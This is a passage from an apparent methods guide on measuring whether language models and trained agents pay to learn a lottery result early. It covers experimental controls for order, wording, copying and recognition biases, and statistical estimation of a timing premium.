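The same comparison can be used in the timing test. In half of the conversations, the sample prompt can add that at step five the model may swap its step-ten payment for a sure 4 points, also paid at step ten. A model that hasn't seen the draw should keep its payment, which is worth 5 points on average. One that has seen it should keep 9 points after a high draw and take 4 after a low one, for an average of 6.5. Seeing the draw early is then worth 1.5 points, or about 3.5 per cent of the average total of 42.5.

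If the reduction for early news also applies to the guaranteed points, a model that chooses only to maximise points should accept a 3 per cent reduction and refuse a 5 per cent one when the exchange is available. It should refuse both when the exchange is unavailable. If a model makes the same choices with and without the exchange, its choices don't depend on whether the news is useful.

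## Other explanations of a language model's choices, and the controls for them

A language model that picks the early option in 70 per cent of trials may still have no timing preference, even if it reliably takes the cheaper of two late options and so evidently understands prices. It might favour whichever option is listed first, copy what people do in experiments, or ask for information out of habit. An even split is also hard to interpret, because the model may be indifferent or may not have understood what the options do. To separate these explanations, a tester changes parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect a timing preference, and other parts that should affect the choices of any model that understands the trial.

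### The order and labels of the options

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests how sellers can influence language models that shop for a user. The agents chose the first product in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent of those where a persuasive cue on one product was worth less than 3 per cent of that product's price to the agent. This fits the earlier finding that order matters most when a model is nearly indifferent.

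The direction of the bias varies between models, so no single correction would suit them all. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, but Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 picked the second 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time. Training may be one source of the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training, and warns that these could pass it on to the language models.

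The basic control is to swap the order of the options. Suppose a tester always lists the early option first, and the model chooses it in 70 of 100 trials. The tester then runs 100 trials with the late option first, and the model chooses the early option in only 30. Across both sets, the model chose the option listed first 70 per cent of the time but the early option only half the time, so the combined results show no preference for early news.

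Swapping the order is not enough if the model also likes one of the labels. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models favour positions or labels, and cites a preference for the label "A" across 43 models that persisted when the experimenters randomised the order. In the next example, the model has no timing preference and a temperature of 1. Being first adds 0.5 to an option's score, and the label K adds 0.35. The table shows how often it chooses the early option:

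| | Early option is K | Early option is M |
|---|---|---|
| Early option first | 70% | 54% |
| Early option second | 46% | 30% |

A tester who swapped the order but always called the early option K would average 70 and 46 per cent and report that the model chose early news 58 per cent of the time, whereas the average of all four versions is 50 per cent.

Balancing can hide a real preference when the position bias is strong. Suppose a model would choose the early option 70 per cent of the time if position had no effect, but being first adds 3 to an option's score. The model then chooses the early option 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 10 per cent when it comes second, an average of only 54 per cent. Averaging the differences in score instead, as in the previous section, recovers the 70 per cent.

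The shopping agents favored the first product more strongly when they were shown images, choosing it almost every time. The tester should therefore name the circle and square in words instead of showing pictures.

Balanced designs can work well. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with the positions balanced. On a scale from 0, where position and choice are unrelated, to 1, where position determines the choice, the association was between 0.05 and 0.09. However, the responses differed in content, which gave the models more to base a choice on than the timing of a signal would.

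The earlier negative control, in which two options differ only in name, is a better check than adding a third reply, "no preference", for indifferent models. Any consistent choice between the two options measures the bias directly. A third reply might also alter the preference being tested, since Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

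### Wording and language

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to decide for a user whether to accept money in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or feeling pain. They varied the payment and found the amount at which each model accepted half the time. GPT-4o's amount for an hour's wait was €5.32 when the prompt described the user in the third person, but €2.49 when the user asked for help directly.

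Translation had larger effects. Llama 3.3 70B accepted €0.96 in English and €6.14 in French, but refused even €1,000 in Chinese. Its answers had hardly changed under the rewordings in English, so a model that looks stable in one language may not be stable in another. Cedro and colleagues also found that, in one case, a single space in the prompt changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from yes to no, even at temperature zero.

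With so much variation, a timing premium measured with one prompt is almost no evidence of a preference. The tester should write several versions of the prompt, translate each into a few languages, and have someone translate them back to check that the rules are still the same. The size of the premium may vary between versions, but if its sign also varies, the model's choices depend on the wording, as people's do when the choice is presented as a two-stage lottery.

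Prompts should state chances as numbers. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), models chose between a prize with a stated percentage chance and the same prize with a chance described in words. The percentage at which a model was indifferent between the two showed how it interpreted the words. Qwen2.5-32B treated "likely" as about 65 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash as 46 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B as 5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for people. The phrase "with equal chance" in the sample prompt is probably clearer than "likely", but "with a 50% chance of each" is safer.

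The sample prompt has another weakness. It says that the shape under option K reveals the draw, while the shape under option M is "picked at random and unrelated to the draw". A model may avoid M because that description makes the shape sound pointless. The options can instead have matching descriptions:

- "At step 1, a shape shows the draw for this round."
- "At step 1, a shape shows the draw for another round."

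The model should take no part in the other round. Both options now offer a fact, and the sentences describing them are almost equally long. The replies should be equally long too, because a model trained to be brief might avoid an option that requires more writing. Having the model reply "next" at every step under both options achieves this. Names such as "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret", which worked in an experiment with people, would hint to a language model which option is more attractive.

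### Free offers and round numbers

Each model that Cedro and colleagues tested also tended to reject or undervalue money that the user could get for free in at least one of the four scenarios. Some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the experimenters asked why, they often got the answer that the offer was suspicious. People sometimes turn down free money for the same reason.

A model that distrusts free benefits could refuse early news when it is free but accept it in exchange for a few points, because the exchange makes the offer look more normal. If the model chose the early option more often once it meant giving up 1 per cent of the points, a tester might mistake this for a strong preference about timing. To check, the tester can offer two late options that are identical except that one gives more points. If the model turns down the option with more points, it distrusts free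 benefits in general. The tester can then give a reason for the difference, such as "the experiment varies the points from round to round", and see whether the refusals stop.

Some models also refused payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts. DeepSeek-V3 did this when the user had to wait for an appointment, and Llama when the user had to wait for food. The price ladder suggested earlier includes a cut of 10 per cent, which is also a round number, so the tester should add cuts of 9 and 11 per cent. A timing preference should produce similar choices at all three prices. The tester can also state the price in points in half of the trials, because a 10 per cent cut to the lottery with an average total of 41 points is 4.1 points, which isn't a round number.

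Asking the models to reason before they answered reduced both problems. In the waiting scenario, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stopped rejecting free money, and three other models rejected it less often. But reasoning also changed the amounts at which models accepted and made their choices noisier, so it is another condition to vary, not just a way to get the correct answer. All six models are from 2024 and early 2025, so a tester has to check whether a current model has either problem.

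### Copying people

Most people in the experiments described earlier chose to learn a result early when doing so was free. A language model might make the same choice only because its training text describes many people who do.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models adopt preferences that people are said to have. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth exactly the same. In some prompts they added that people preferred Tenits, and even chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In others they reversed the preference. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure payment in a single currency.

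When the sure payment was also 10 units, so that copying people's preference cost nothing, 37.5 per cent of the agents (each a separate conversation) took it in the currency that people preferred but not in the other one. When the sure payment was only 5 units, so that copying cost half of the expected reward, 17.0 per cent still did. If models copy people's timing preferences in the same way, a price ladder will reduce the effect of copying without removing it.

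The copying was also superficial. In another version, people in the prompts chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth the same. The models favoured Tenits about as much as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every conversation that people preferred Tenits. In an experiment on losses, reports about 43 people influenced the models as much as reports about 10,583.

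Reported human behaviour affected GPT-4o's choices more when a lottery could win $6 or lose $5 than when it could win or lose $6, although only the second lottery had the same expected value as the alternative. GPT-4o was already slightly averse to losses, and Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that copying is strongest when the model is close to indifferent. If so, a model that only counts points would copy most when early and late news earn the same number of points.

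These prompts stated what people preferred, whereas in a timing test a model would have to draw on its training. The experiments show that two models from 2024 readily adopted a preference given in the prompt. This makes it plausible that a model would copy people's preferences from its training, but doesn't demonstrate it.

The tester can look for copying in three ways:

- **Report opposite findings.** Some prompts mention an experiment in which most people chose early news, some mention one in which most chose late news, and the rest mention neither. Both reports can be true, since people's choices depend on the wording. Suppose the model chooses the early option 85 per cent of the time after one report, 40 per cent after the other and 60 per cent after neither. It is easily influenced by what people do, so its 60 per cent may also come from human examples.
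- **Ask for predictions.** In separate conversations, the model predicts what most people would choose in each of 20 versions of the trial, including some with losses. If it copies people, its own choices should rise and fall with its predictions. A model that still chooses early news where it expects people to avoid it is probably not copying them.
- **Show all the prices at once.** When GPT-4o answered a whole list of lotteries together in a follow-up by Yechiam and Tarabeih, reported human behaviour affected its answers only where following it cost nothing. A model that still gives up points for early news when it sees the full price ladder is less likely to be copying without regard to the cost.

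### Recognising the experiment

A model may also recognise the test. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models questions from well-known psychology experiments. On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer four times, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three times and the older Claude 2 once. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, larger and newer models did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

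Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes larger models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help them reason about beliefs. Models could also show a similar pattern by recalling text from their training, because many books and papers report how people answered and, for questions about beliefs, the correct answer. These results alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

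A model that recognizes a timing test may repeat the usual human result and choose early news, or it may follow the economist's analysis and refuse to pay for early news, even if it would have paid in an unfamiliar setting. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors made their answers somewhat more rational, so the prompt should not assign such a role.

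An unfamiliar cover story makes both recognition and copying less likely. For example:

> A kiln holds one sealed tile, with a 50% chance of being blue and a 50% chance of being grey. Your score rises by 4 in each of the first nine hours. In the tenth hour it rises by 9 if the tile is blue and by 1 if it is grey. In the first hour you hear a bell or a horn.

The sound depends on this tile under one option and on a tile in another kiln under the other. The payoffs and timing are the same as in the sample prompt, but the story doesn't mention a lottery, a game or a prize. It also can't suggest a use for the news. If the sound could mean that the kiln was faulty, a sensible model would choose to find out early in case the warning helped prevent damage.

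The tester can ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the prompt resembles a known experiment and what people usually do in it. If the model names an experiment for the lottery but not for the kiln, and chooses early news only in the lottery, recognition is a likely explanation. If the model can't name an experiment, that is weaker evidence against recognition, because texts that it can't identify may still influence its choices.

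### Gathering information out of habit

Models that use tools learn to search before they answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the search stops working. The agents answered questions using a small set of paragraphs and could take up to eight actions. In some trials, the experimenters replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph.

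The seven agents recognised these results as useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But after judging five results in a row to be useless, five of the agents stopped to answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right when the experimenters made it answer after five useless results, but it answered only one of them when it could choose.

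A penalty for searching did not reliably fix this. With a correct answer worth 1 point and each action deducting 0.05, the smaller models still tended to wait until their last action to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but it stopped searching whether or not its results had been useful. In another variation, when Qwen3-32B could reason at length first, it answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with a broken search, compared with 11 per cent without such reasoning. It searched less, but again regardless of how useful the results were.

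The experiment isn't a pure test of useless information, because a broken search sometimes recovered after one to three failures. The basic prompt also didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Continuing to search was therefore more reasonable than the results alone suggest. Still, a model that can identify information as useless may not choose accordingly. A timing test needs correct answers to comprehension questions, but they don't show that the model used that information when it chose.

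If learning the result early requires a tool call and learning it late doesn't, a model that habitually calls tools will choose the early option. The tester can control for this by reversing the setup in half of the trials, so that the result appears at step one unless the model calls a tool to postpone it. A model that calls whatever tool it has 80 per cent of the time would learn the result early in 80 per cent of the original trials and 20 per cent of the reversed ones, or half overall.

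A model with a habit of seeking information, not just a habit of using tools, would choose early news in both versions. The irrelevant second lottery suggested in the first section can detect this habit. One option reveals the draw for another round at step one, and the other reveals it at step ten. Under both options, the model learns about its own draw at step ten.

### Missing the information

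Conversely, a model may see information and do nothing with it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' working environments. In Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

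| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | More than 90% | Less than 7% |

The agents were able to use the solutions. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to run the solution file in Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95 per cent of runs. Just asking it to reflect on what it had seen when it found the file raised its use from 37 to 53 per cent. More reasoning also made agents more likely to use the solution, while an extra file-editing tool made them less likely to. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, which fits the argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that changing how an agent samples its actions is not the same as making it learn from what it finds.

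The signal in a timing test is easier to notice than the solution was, because the prompt announces the signal and explains its meaning, whereas nobody told these agents to expect a solution. But an agent that overlooks something as valuable as a solution could also ignore a signal such as a circle or a square, and its choices would then look like indifference to timing.

The positive control from the previous section, in which the model can exchange its final payment for a sure 4 points, is therefore essential. Suppose a model chooses the early option 50 per cent of the time when the news is useless. If it chooses the early option 95 per cent of the time when the exchange is available, it can recognise useful news, and the 50 per cent result is good evidence of indifference. If it does so only 52 per cent of the time with the exchange, the 50 per cent result is almost no evidence about its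 preferences.

The tester should also include forced trials, in which the model always sees the result early, to distinguish two ways of failing this check. A model that exchanges its payment only after a low draw in these trials, but doesn't choose the early option when it can, is able to use the news but fails to plan for it. A model that makes the exchange regardless of the shape has missed or misunderstood the signal. A reminder such as "consider what each shape means" may help, but the tester should add it to both options and to the trials with useless news. Otherwise, the reminder itself could explain the difference.

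### Doubting the rules

A model may understand the prompt but not believe it. It might suspect that the draw isn't final, or that the tester will later offer a decision in which the news is useful. The evidence that models have such suspicions is mixed. Some of the models that refused free money called the offer suspicious. But when Engländer and colleagues had another model check the reasoning of agents that had seen a solution and not used it, that model found no case of an agent suspecting a trap.

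The tester can calculate how strongly the model would have to doubt that early news is useless for that doubt to justify its choice. In the lottery with an average total of 41 points, suppose the model thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret offer to exchange its payment for 4 points. Early news is then worth 0.15 points, so the model should give up at most about 0.4 per cent of its points for it. Even if the offer were certain, early news would be worth only 1.5 points, while a 5 per cent cut takes away 2.05. A small doubt can therefore explain choosing early news when it is free, but not accepting a 5 per cent cut to get it.

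Other doubts about the trial could justify giving up more points to see the draw early. If the model could turn a low draw into a high one after seeing it, early news would be worth 4 points on average. The model would have to assign this a probability of at least 51 per cent for it to justify the 5 per cent cut. That would be a serious misunderstanding of the trial, and simple questions should reveal it, such as "Can the draw still change?", "Could seeing it at step one increase your points?" and "How likely is another decision before step ten?"

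Such questions could influence the choice, so Zhang and colleagues asked theirs in a copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again. A tester can make such a copy just before the model chooses, which also ensures that the answers are about the exact prompt the model has read.

The tester can also give the model evidence that the result is fixed before it chooses. Before the choice, the program combines the result with a long random string and shows the model a fingerprint of the two. After step ten, the program reveals the string, and an agent that can run code checks that the fingerprint matches. A few practice rounds let the model confirm that the draws were fixed in advance. If the model chooses early news less often with this evidence than without it, doubt about the draw was part of the reason it chose early news.

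### Using the controls together

The controls work best when the tester runs every combination of them. If the tester swaps the order only in English and uses the kiln story only in French, for example, a change in the results could come from the language, the story or the order. Two settings each for order, labels, wording, language and story give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the prompt. Testing each version 25 times at each of the 11 prices used earlier would take 8,800 conversations.

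To run fewer conversations, a tester can keep the 1,100 planned in the previous section and spread the 32 versions evenly over them at random. Each version would then appear only about 34 times, but every comparison between two settings would still use all the data. For example, the early option would come first in about 550 conversations and second in the other 550. The two stories would be split the same way. The trials with useful news and with an irrelevant draw need separate conversations because they change the task, not just its description.

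The invented results below show how often four models choose to see a draw early when both options give the same reward. The order and labels of the options are balanced in every row.

| Version of the trial | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery story, useless news | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Kiln story, useless news | 69% | 51% | 71% | 50% |
| Draw for another round | 51% | 50% | 69% | 49% |
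| Useful news | 96% | 95% | 97% | 51% |

A tester who ran only the trial in the top row would describe Models A, B and C the same way. Model B's preference disappears when the familiar story is removed, so copying or recognition probably explains it. Model C chooses to see any draw early, whether or not the draw affects its own reward. Model D splits its choices evenly, but it also ignores news that would earn it more points, so the even split isn't evidence of indifference. Only Model A's choices fit a preference for early news about its own reward, and the tester should still check whether it will give up points to get that news.

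## Estimating the preference and deciding what it shows

Model A in the last table chose early news about its own reward 70 per cent of the time when both options gave the same reward. That rate doesn't show how much reward the model would give up for early news. A strong preference with a lot of random variation in choices can produce the same rate as a weak preference with very little. To tell the two apart, the tester needs choices in which picking early news reduces the reward by several different amounts.

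### From choices to a timing premium

Let x be the extra cost of the early option, as a percentage of expected reward. It is negative when the late option is the one that pays less. If p is the probability of choosing the early option, the usual model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βx

α measures how strongly the agent prefers to learn early when both options give the same reward, and β measures how strongly it responds to x, the reward it gives up to learn early. The agent is equally likely to choose either option when x = α/β, so α/β is the timing premium.

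In this invented example, a language model answers 100 prompts at each of seven prices, and all 700 prompts have different wording.

| Extra cost of the early option | −15% | −10% | −5% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choices out of 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 69 | 45 | 23 | 10 |

The best fit has α = 0.80 and β = 0.20, which gives a premium P of 4.0 per cent. The uncertainty in P depends on the uncertainty in both numbers and on how they vary together:

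Var(P) ≈ [Var(α) + P² Var(β) − 2P Cov(α, β)]/β²

In the example, the variance is (0.0128 + 0.0033 − 0.0052)/0.04, or about 0.27. The standard error is its square root, 0.52 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 5.0 per cent.

An agent with the same α would choose free early news 69 per cent of the time whatever its β, but its premium would be 0.4 per cent with β = 2 and 40 per cent with β = 0.02. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this general kind to separate randomness from preference when language models divide money or search for jobs.

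The formula for the variance fails when β is small. For the agent with β = 0.02 and the same seven prices, it gives an interval from 7 to 73 per cent. It is safer to test, for each possible premium P, whether α − βP could be zero, and keep the values that pass. That gives an interval from 21 to 205 per cent, but no agent can give up more than 100 per cent of its reward. The tester should then report that prices barely affected the agent's choices, and report no estimate of the premium. The same applies if β is negative, as it would be for the models in You and colleagues' study that asked for help more often when it cost more.

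Very large cuts help check comprehension but can distort the fit. The model in the example should accept a 90 per cent cut about once in 30 million choices, so a single mistaken acceptance would make the fitted β much too small. The tester can leave that cut out or, as Bennett and colleagues did, allow for a small rate of mistakes at every size of cut.

An agent that switches sharply causes the opposite problem. If it always takes the early option at 3 per cent and never at 4, the best-fitting β is infinite. Wang and colleagues met this problem in *AI Revealed Preferences* when they offered models a shorter or a longer version of the same task. To keep the estimate finite, they added a few imaginary choices at the shortest and longest lengths, split evenly between the two versions. For a timing test, it is simpler to report that the premium lies between 3 and 4 per cent.

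Finally, the model needs a term for the order of the options. Leaving it out makes the curve flatter, so the agent looks less sensitive to the reward it gives up than it is. If the design balances the order, the omission doesn't move the point at which the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

### An example: what a hotel view is worth to a language model

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated prices in this way for six features of a hotel room. They asked language models to choose a room for a user from each of 240 pairs, which varied in view, floor, price and other features. They fitted a logistic model to each language model's choices and divided the coefficient for each feature by the coefficient for price. The estimated price of access to the hotel's club was HK$849 a night for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349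 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 for guests in an earlier study.

The models ran at temperature zero, where a model should give nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt. The logistic curve still made sense because its randomness represented differences between the 240 pairs. A timing test at temperature zero likewise needs many different prompts at each price, since repeating one prompt 100 times would give roughly the same answer each time.

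The estimates broke down in three ways that could also affect a timing test:

- **Order.** Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. Llama 3.3 70B traded features against price, but favoured the first of two equal rooms by odds of about 7 to 1. Reversing the order reduced its value for a harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193.
- **A single rule.** When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room. Its choices were perfectly consistent, but there was no trade-off to estimate.
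- **A price effect near zero or in the wrong direction.** When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. A ratio can grow this large when the number it divides by is close to zero. When Reusens and colleagues added examples of expensive past choices, Gemini preferred higher prices, and they reported no values for it.

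Even when the method worked, the estimates depended on wording. Removing a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails cut the value of club access by about half in all three models. A longer description of the view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. An interval of 3 to 5 per cent based on one description of the early option therefore leaves out variation due to wording, which may be the largest source of uncertainty. The tester should estimate the premium separately for each wording and report how much the estimates vary.

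### How many independent choices a test needs

Suppose an agent chooses the early option 60 per cent of the time when both options pay the same, and the tester wants to distinguish this from 50 per cent. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of choices is

n = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4))/0.1]² ≈ 194

The number falls to 47 if the true rate is 70 per cent and rises to 783 if it is 55 per cent. For a premium, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a shortcut, which is to take 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting. In the invented example, that is 2.8 × 0.52, or about 1.5 per cent of reward.

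These calculations assume independent choices. Sampling the same prompt 194 times shows how often the model chooses early news in reply to that prompt, but not how often it would with other wordings. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't need the samples. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that a model's most probable choices settled quickly under repeated sampling, while choices differed widely between models. More samples from one model are therefore a poor substitute for testing others.

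When the tester samples each prompt m times, a standard formula gives the number of independent choices that n choices are worth:

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two choices from the same prompt. The 1,100 conversations in the previous section are spread over 32 versions of the prompt, about 34 each. If ρ is 0.1, meaning that choice rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, the 1,100 choices carry as much information as about 255 independent ones. Repeating the same versions more times can never raise that number above 32/0.1 = 320.

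Repeated runs can be very misleading. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared two conditions over three runs of each model and got a standardised effect size above 30, when 0.8 usually counts as large. The paper warns against taking this at face value, because the runs differed only through small server irregularities and so had almost no spread.

For reinforcement learning, each trained network counts as one independent observation. Ten thousand trials with one frozen network can show what that network prefers, but they are weak evidence of what the training method usually produces. If 20 networks trained from different seeds have an average premium of 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for the average is about 2.1 to 3.9 per cent, however many trials each network completed.

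A *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new data sets from the original one, has to resample the same units. You et al. drew whole questions, keeping each question's answers under all 54 conditions together. In a timing test, the tester should draw whole prompts or whole networks, each with its choices at every price.

### Showing that an agent is indifferent

If a test finds no significant premium, the agent may be indifferent or the test may be too small. An estimate of 0.4 per cent with a standard error of 3 percentage points is not significant, but a true premium of 5 per cent could plausibly produce it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and recommends an *equivalence test*.

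The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest premium too small to matter. The tester then tests two hypotheses separately, that the premium is at or above the margin and that it is at or below minus the margin. If the tester can reject both at the 5 per cent level, the premium counts as close enough to zero. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin. An estimate of 0.4 per cent with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points has an interval from −0.5 to 1.3 per cent, so it passes with a margin of 2 per cent but fails with a margin of 1 per cent.

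The tester must choose the margin before seeing the data because the result depends so much on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated its margins from the data afterwards, so it claims only to have ruled out effects at least as large as those margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

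The margin must also be smaller than the effects the rival theories predict. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges that its 5-point margin equalled its threshold for recognising a preference, so passing the test did not rule out a preference. In a timing test, the agent with Epstein-Zin preferences should give up 14.7 per cent and the agent with a fixed penalty per step should give up 9 per cent, so a margin of 2 per cent would exclude both.

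Showing indifference from choice rates alone takes many choices. If an agent chooses each option half the time, the tester needs about 860 independent choices for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate lies between 45 and 55 per cent. The tester should run the test on each network separately, because an average across networks can pass even when half of them would give up 5 per cent for early news and the other half would give up 5 per cent for late news.

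The test could also let the model answer that it is indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied models' values with two extra replies, "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide". Adding a third reply can change how a model chooses between the other two, so it belongs in a separate set of trials. If a model answers "equal preference" when both options offer the same reward, and takes the option with the higher reward as soon as they differ, its stated indifference is consistent with its choices.

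### Checking that the data can separate rival models

Some theories predict such similar choices that even a large experiment can't distinguish them. In the basic trial, a fixed penalty per uncertain step produces a premium of 9 per cent, and Bennett and colleagues' multiplying penalty produces one of 8.6 per cent. With a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, the data would fit either theory. The tester therefore also needs trials with doubled rewards, which change the premium only under the fixed penalty.

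The length of the wait is less helpful for distinguishing the theories. In the earlier example with a paid wait, the Epstein-Zin agent would give up 14.7 per cent to learn the result nine steps sooner and 5.6 per cent to learn it four steps sooner. An agent with a fixed penalty per step that also gave up 14.7 per cent for nine steps would give up 6.5 per cent for four, only 0.9 points more. A tester who measured both premiums as precisely as in the invented example and picked the closer theory would be wrong about 21 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent with three times as many choices.

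These cases are simple enough to calculate. For a full design with noise, order effects and several waits, the tester can use simulation before running the experiment:

1. Write a program that chooses as each theory predicts, with a realistic amount of noise.
2. Have each program complete the planned trials 1,000 times.
3. Fit every theory to every set of simulated choices, with a penalty for theories that have more adjustable numbers.
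4. Count how often the best-fitting theory is the one that produced the choices.

If the Epstein-Zin program's choices fit the fixed-cost theory best in 400 of 1,000 simulations, a good fit to real data is weak evidence for either theory. The tester can change the design, or claim only that the agent has a premium. The simulations should also include an agent that is indifferent to timing but favours the first option. If the analysis finds a timing preference for this agent in many more than 5 per cent of the simulations, the analysis is faulty.

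### Checking that the choices are stable

Wang and colleagues show how to test whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking. They had 20 models choose between questions to answer and between tasks from different occupations, then looked at sets of three options. A model that prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, has no consistent ranking of them. Such cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 for the choices between questions.

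Position bias explains part of this. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever of two occupational tasks came first by odds of 257 to 1, and a bias that strong easily produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 and no longer significant for occupational tasks.

A timing test can make the same check with news at steps one, five and ten. Under some theories, the sizes of the preferences must be consistent as well as their directions. The Epstein-Zin agent gives up 5.6 per cent to move the news from step five to step one, and 14.7 per cent to move it from step ten to step one. It therefore keeps 0.944 and 0.853 of the original amount, so it should give up 1 − 0.853/0.944, or about 9.6 per cent, to move the news from step ten to step five. If the tester measures 2 per cent instead, the agent may have a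 special liking for step one, or the theory is wrong.

Choices may be less stable in a timing test than in simpler tasks. Cook and colleagues inferred how much models valued the future from the job offers they accepted or rejected, and found these choices less consistent than the models' decisions about dividing money. Like a timing test, the job-offer task unfolds over several steps. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested choices between short-term and long-term options, some of the 30 models changed their choices by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others hardly changed theirs. The paper treats a choice that reverses when the options are reordered or relabeled as a response to the form of the question, not a preference.

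### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

A tester who finds a stable premium could mean any of three things by saying that the agent values early information intrinsically, and each needs different evidence.

**The choice persists when the news is useless now.** The tests in the previous sections measure this directly. The tester needs to calculate that the news is worth zero in the trial, find a premium greater than zero, and show that the agent understood the rules. How the agent was trained doesn't matter for this meaning.

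**The agent's objective rewards getting the news.** For a reinforcement-learning agent, the tester can check this by reading the reward and the learning rule. For a language model, the tester has to look at how the developer trained it. *From Search to Decision* (2026) describes methods that teach models when to look things up. Some reward improvement in the final result, and others reward the information gained. A model trained in the second way has been rewarded for information itself, though not necessarily for getting it sooner. The agent's choices alone can't show what its objective rewards, because a trained network may pursue something its reward didn't include, as the agents that collected spare keys did.

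The comparison of two training histories described earlier tests whether a reinforcement-learning agent prefers early knowledge because such knowledge was useful in training. For language models, a tester could compare versions of one model from different stages of training. This may be possible with OLMo 2. According to Cook and colleagues, its developer has released the training code, samples of the data and saved copies of the model. If the preference first appeared after training with search tools, the past usefulness of early knowledge would be a likely cause.

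Wang and colleagues call several of the preferences they found "emergent" because the models' training doesn't obviously explain them. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, since they had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training for comparison. Even if the earliest version showed a premium for early knowledge, some doubt would remain, because the text it learned from describes many people who benefited from early news.

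The table applies the three meanings to agents from earlier sections, each of which could pass the basic test.

| Agent | Chooses useless early news | Objective values early news | Taste has another source than past usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.1 points for each informed step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epstein-Zin preferences with a < r and a paid wait | Yes | Yes, because of how it values risk over time | Yes |
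| Learned to look early when it could sell its claim | Yes | No | No |
| Loses track of the payment after an uninformative cue | Yes | No | Yes |

The last agent prefers early news because of a fault in its memory. The origin of this preference has nothing to do with usefulness, but few people would call the preference an intrinsic taste. The third meaning is therefore too weak to use on its own.

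### Why removing a preference by training does not explain it

The experiment on training histories ends with further training in which choosing useless early news reduces the reward by 5 per cent. If the agent stops choosing it, that doesn't prove it only ever wanted the news for its usefulness, because training on reward removes any behaviour that loses reward, whatever caused it.

In a simple agent, a single number θ determines the probability p of choosing the early option, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the early option gives R_E points on average and the late one R_L, the agent's expected reward is pR_E + (1 − p)R_L, and training changes θ in proportion to

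p(1 − p)(R_E − R_L)

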